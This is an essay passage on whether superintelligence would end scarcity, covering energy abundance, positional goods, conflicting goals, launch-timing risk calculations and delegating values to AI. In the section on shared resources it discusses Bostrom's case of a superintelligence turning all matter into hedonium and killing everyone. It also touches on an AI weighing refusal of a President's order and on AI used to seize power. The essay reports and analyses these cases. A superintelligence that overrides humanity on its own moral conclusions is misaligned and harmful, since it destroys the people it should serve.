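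Some goals may also be impossible. Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody can be certain even a superintelligence could build a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture all of a star's energy output.

### The best case for abundance

Suppose a superintelligence captured all the Sun's energy and shared it equally among eight billion people. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so each person would get about 5 × 10^16 watts. People now use a little over 2,000 watts each on average, so each person would have about 20 trillion times as much as they use now, and more than 2,000 times what all of humanity uses today.

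Giving everyone a hundred times as much energy as they use now would take one part in 200 billion of the Sun's output. People want only so much food, warmth and transport. If they wanted nothing else, the shadow price of energy would be zero, and nobody would have to choose between heating a hospital and lighting a school.

Even if there is enough in total, some people may not get enough. Farmers already grow enough food for everyone, but hundreds of millions of people still go hungry. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there could be thousands of AI and robot assistants per person, but warn that a few people might keep most of the gains. The economist Ioana Marinescu told Fortune that those who benefit from AI might ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems.

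Musk also predicts that money will become irrelevant because machines will produce so much that prices collapse. People would still have to choose as long as they wanted more electricity and mass than was available.

Past growth gives mixed evidence on whether supply can catch up with wants. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people would be four to eight times richer and would hardly need to work. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom estimated that people work perhaps 25 per cent less than in 1930 and have taken most of the gain as extra consumption. But in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of far more modest means, which suggests a limit to the benefit people can get from much of what money can buy today.

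### Wants without a ceiling

Future technology may offer better uses for a fortune. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom points out that people might use extra resources to expand their mental powers or prolong their lives indefinitely. He adds that it is far from clear that the value of doing so would fall sharply as they used more.

The desire for more people has no obvious ceiling either. Bostrom uses an estimate that the resources around one star could support 10^42 operations per second, and assumes that simulating a human brain takes 10^17. On those figures, the resources around the Sun could support 10^25 human minds at once, or about 10^15 for each person alive today. Someone who believes that every additional happy life makes the world better could use that whole share and still want more.

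Population growth could also use up the supply without anyone intending it. A 20-trillion-fold increase is about 44 doublings. If the population doubled every 25 years, energy per person would be back at today's level in 1,100 years. If the population consisted of digital minds that each made a copy every month, this would take less than four years. Digital minds might need much less energy than people, but using a thousandth as much would allow only ten more doublings. People could prevent this by limiting the number of new minds, but then they would have to decide who may create them.

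Competition can also absorb any amount of computing. Genewein and colleagues mention cyber-defence, where cheaper AI encourages both attackers and defenders to use far more of it. If both sides double their computing, neither may be any safer, but either would be at risk if it stopped alone. A treaty could limit how much each side uses, if each could check that the other was complying.

### Rank and originals

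Some goods are valuable because other people don't have them. The economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods in the 1970s. Bostrom's example is two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht. If one has a yacht 200 metres long and the other builds one of 210 metres, the first needs an even longer one to get back in front. Only one of them can have the biggest yacht, however rich they both become.

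Land is similarly limited, because a particular bay has room for only so many houses. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left for humans?* argues that if people became fantastically rich but stayed on Earth, housing could absorb much of the wealth, as it does in rich countries now. Settling space would add a great deal of room, but none on that bay. A machine could copy a Rembrandt atom by atom, but the copy wouldn't satisfy a collector who wants the original.

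This matters less if people compete on more measures, so that someone who will never own the biggest yacht may own the fastest. A sufficiently realistic virtual world could also give each billionaire the biggest yacht, though this would satisfy only those who care about the experience of owning it and not about whether they really own it.

A more radical solution is to change what people want. Bostrom's 2003 list of technologies a superintelligence would probably develop includes fine control of human emotion and motivation. If people no longer wanted to outrank each other, nobody would have to lose. But someone would first have to decide whether to remove desires such as envy and ambition, and which to remove first.

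What remains seems trivial in the case of yachts, since the losing billionaire still has a very large one. Calling it trivial is less convincing for a hill that two religions hold sacred, or for the power to govern a country.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) explores life in a "solved world", where technology is as good as it can get. He told Clearer Thinking that his definition doesn't require every preference to be satisfied. Hammerton (2024) explains in a review that the book is mainly about a further condition, in which machines could do almost anything better than people, including improving the people themselves. Bostrom suggests that people in such a world could set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but chooses to use a club and count the strokes. Strokes are scarce only because the players want them to be, and deciding how to use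 each one is part of the fun.

### Goals that conflict

Two goals can be incompatible even when resources are plentiful. If one group wants to leave Mars untouched and another wants to settle it, more energy won't satisfy both, though a second planet might.

One person's goals can also conflict. *Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, considers a climber who wants Everest to be truly dangerous. Bostrom briefly suggests setting aside zones without machines that could rescue people. But a climber who falls into a crevasse there may beg for help. If society always rescues climbers, it can't offer the real risk they wanted, but if it never does, some of them will die against their wishes.

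Conflict over shared resources is easier to settle when there is a lot to share. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses an extreme case from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If pleasure were objectively the only good, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into hedonium, whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. This would kill everyone, because human brains are not that arrangement.

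Bostrom's compromise was to keep the Milky Way for people and turn everything else into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. This would sacrifice only one of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach. But the Milky Way has at least 10^11 stars, which on Bostrom's figures could run 10^36 blissful minds. A strict believer in maximising pleasure would look at that amount rather than the share of galaxies, and would find the sacrifice enormous.

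Abundance makes bargains like this much easier, because people with limited wants can leave nearly everything to people with unlimited ones. The abundance claim is the strongest of the three, but it holds only in a narrower form. If someone builds the supply and shares it out, people could stop setting priorities among ordinary material needs. They would still have to decide who gets things nobody can duplicate, how many new minds to create, and what to do when one goal rules out another.

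### What delay costs

Even if everyone would eventually have enough, some people could die before then. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about two every second.

Suppose a superintelligence can cure two diseases, but each cure needs all its laboratories for half a year. One disease kills 10,000 people a day and the other kills 2,000. Starting with the deadlier disease saves about 1.5 million more lives than starting with the other. If the work went a thousand times faster, each cure would take a little over four hours, and the better order would still save about 1,500 more lives.

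Sometimes the less deadly disease should come first. If its cure takes one month and the cure for the deadlier disease takes six, doing the quick one first saves about 60,000 more lives. The general rule is to divide each disease's deaths per day by the time its cure takes, and to start with the disease that has the higher result.

Order can also change which dangers people face. Bostrom's 2003 ethics paper considers advanced nanotechnology, which people might use in war or terrorism. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it could protect us from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, we have to survive both. Suppose each carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a successful superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology completely. The total risk is then 10 per cent if superintelligence comes first and 19 per cent if nanotechnology does. McAleese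 (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues more generally that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce the total risk if AI is the main danger, and to increase it if other dangers are greater.

*Astronomical Waste* estimates the losses from delay on a much larger scale. Bostrom takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, to have about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. This seems to favour hurrying.

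Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because extinction would prevent all of those lives. Suppose the stars would support people for a billion years. A delay of ten million years would then lose 1 per cent of those lives, the same expected loss as raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point. By the same calculation, spending a century on safety is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than one in ten million. Someone who wants to maximise the number of good lives should therefore put safety far ahead of speed.

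The answer changes if only people who are alive now count. In *Optimal Timing*, Bostrom takes their average remaining life to be 40 years. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, they could expect around 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it increases average life expectancy if

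(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would raise the average from 40 years to only 60, the threshold is 33 per cent. It also falls if people value extra centuries less than the years they already expect. If 1,400 years were worth only six times as much as 40, the threshold would be 83 per cent.

Launching immediately is not always best even by this standard, because safety research may reduce the risk. Let P be the remaining chance of catastrophe, r the yearly rate at which research reduces it, and m the ordinary death rate, here 1/40 a year. Ignoring the value of the years spent waiting, which is small next to 1,400, the best time to launch is when

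rP = m(1 − P).

Before that point, another month of research prevents more expected deaths than the delay causes. The table shows the best length of delay if the risk starts at 20 per cent.

| How fast research reduces the risk | Best wait |
|---|---|
| It halves every month | 6 months |
| It halves every two years | About 3 years |
| It halves every ten years | None |

A long wait makes the most sense when research progresses at a moderate rate, because very fast research makes it unnecessary and very slow research makes it pointless. In Bostrom's own results, the longest waits also occur at moderate rates of progress.

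Bostrom's critics include Olle Häggström, who reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The calculation gives no weight to future generations, which Bostrom deliberately leaves for later work, and this is a serious weakness in using it as a guide to policy. It also needs values for P and r that nobody can measure.

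The speed claim holds for things people can wait for without much loss, such as a better video game, but not when a short wait can be fatal or when the order in which things are done changes the risks.

### Handing over the choice

Bostrom's two calculations give recommended waits that differ by a factor of millions, mostly because only one of them counts people who may never exist. A superintelligence that had to choose a launch date would need to decide whether to count those people before it could calculate how long to wait.

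Delegating a choice changes who makes it, but someone still has to make it. If a hospital with one scanner hires a brilliant manager to run the waiting list, the manager ranks the patients so the doctors don't have to, but the patients still have to wait their turn.

The manager also needs to know what the list is for. If the agent's instructions in the earlier example swapped the weights on its first and third uses, the division would change from 50, 30 and 20 per cent to 20, 30 and 50. Greater intelligence would help the agent get more out of each share, but the agent could not tell from the calculation which weights are right.

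Bostrom proposed asking the superintelligence to help set the weights by estimating how people would judge the outcomes after long, careful thought. This would be much better than writing out a complete list of values by hand. But two people who start with different convictions might still disagree after a thousand years of thought, and somebody would have to decide how to combine their answers. Nobody knows how much of today's moral disagreement would remain after such reflection.

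If moral questions have correct answers, a superintelligence might find them. People would then have to decide whether to follow an answer they hated, such as that they should become hedonium. Some questions about value would remain open even in a world that had gone very well. Hammerton notes that Bostrom suggests intense and beautiful experiences might make up for a loss of purpose but doesn't defend an account of how to weigh the two.

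Developers already face smaller versions of this problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President. If the President orders something that might be unconstitutional, the developers or the AI must rank the two instructions and decide how sure the AI has to be before it refuses. The developers can do this beforehand or leave it to the AI.

But in the same 2003 paper, Bostrom calls the choice of the superintelligence's top-level goal "of the utmost importance" and says our entire future may depend on it. People could delegate most of the work, including scheduling, forecasting and millions of detailed rankings, to a machine they had good reason to trust. They would still have to choose its aims and whom it serves, or accept whatever aims it ended up with.

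### Which problems can wait for later AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it often makes sense to leave a problem for later AI. Suppose AI that can discover drugs will arrive in three years and then take one year to find a cure for a particular disease. If human researchers start looking now, an eight-year search gains nothing because the AI will finish in year four, but a three-year search gets the cure to patients a year earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also leave for later most work on nanotechnology and on technology for changing people's preferences, since both will probably come late.

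Other problems arise before superintelligence is available to help solve them. A small group might use AI well short of superintelligence to seize control of a country or an AI company. Nobody could then count on a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it. AI may also become good at manipulating public debate before anyone can use it to protect that debate.

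Some opportunities close early. Governments are setting rules on autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant space agreement has stood for nearly 60 years. Other measures have to start early because they take a long time. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, so those in charge when superintelligence arrives may have started long before.

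Their most original argument is that people will make some bargains only while they don't know who will win. The United States and China could agree now that whichever first builds superintelligence will share the benefits. Suppose a country has a 20 per cent chance of winning everything, and values any share of the resources at the square root of that share. The gamble is worth 0.2 to it and a guaranteed fifth is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, so it should take the guarantee. After the race, the winner no longer has this reason to share.

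The bargain depends on extra resources becoming less valuable as a country gets more of them. If each extra galaxy is worth as much as the last, the gamble and the guarantee are worth the same, so the argument is weakest for those whose wants have no limit. Both sides would also have to trust the winner to keep its word. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this trust is very hard to establish, and hope that AI can help.

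One objection to all this preparation is that alignment should come first, because nothing else will matter if it fails. That makes alignment extremely important, but it doesn't mean every person and every hour should go to it. A specialist in space law may achieve much more by working on a treaty than on alignment research. Progress on one problem can also make another worse. For example, combining all advanced AI development in a single project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also concentrate power.

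Another objection is that people preparing today will probably prepare for the wrong things. Hardly anyone in 1925 could have foreseen the main problems of the following century. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree, so they favour measures that would help with many problems, such as letting civil servants use the best AI models and training them to do so. They argue that much of this preparation would waste little if it turned out to be unnecessary.

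Their argument about slow institutions seems weaker than the one about power. They say superintelligence wouldn't necessarily make treaties much quicker to negotiate, but they also expect AI to find new bargains and make agreements easier to verify, which could remove some of the usual causes of delay. An early seizure of power would be much harder to undo, because those who held it could refuse AI's help.

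Postponing a problem may itself require early work. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement that nobody will send probes to settle other solar systems without wide approval, so that people have time to consult a superintelligence about how to share those systems. Governments would have to negotiate that agreement before the first probe left, and decide which other negotiations to put off.
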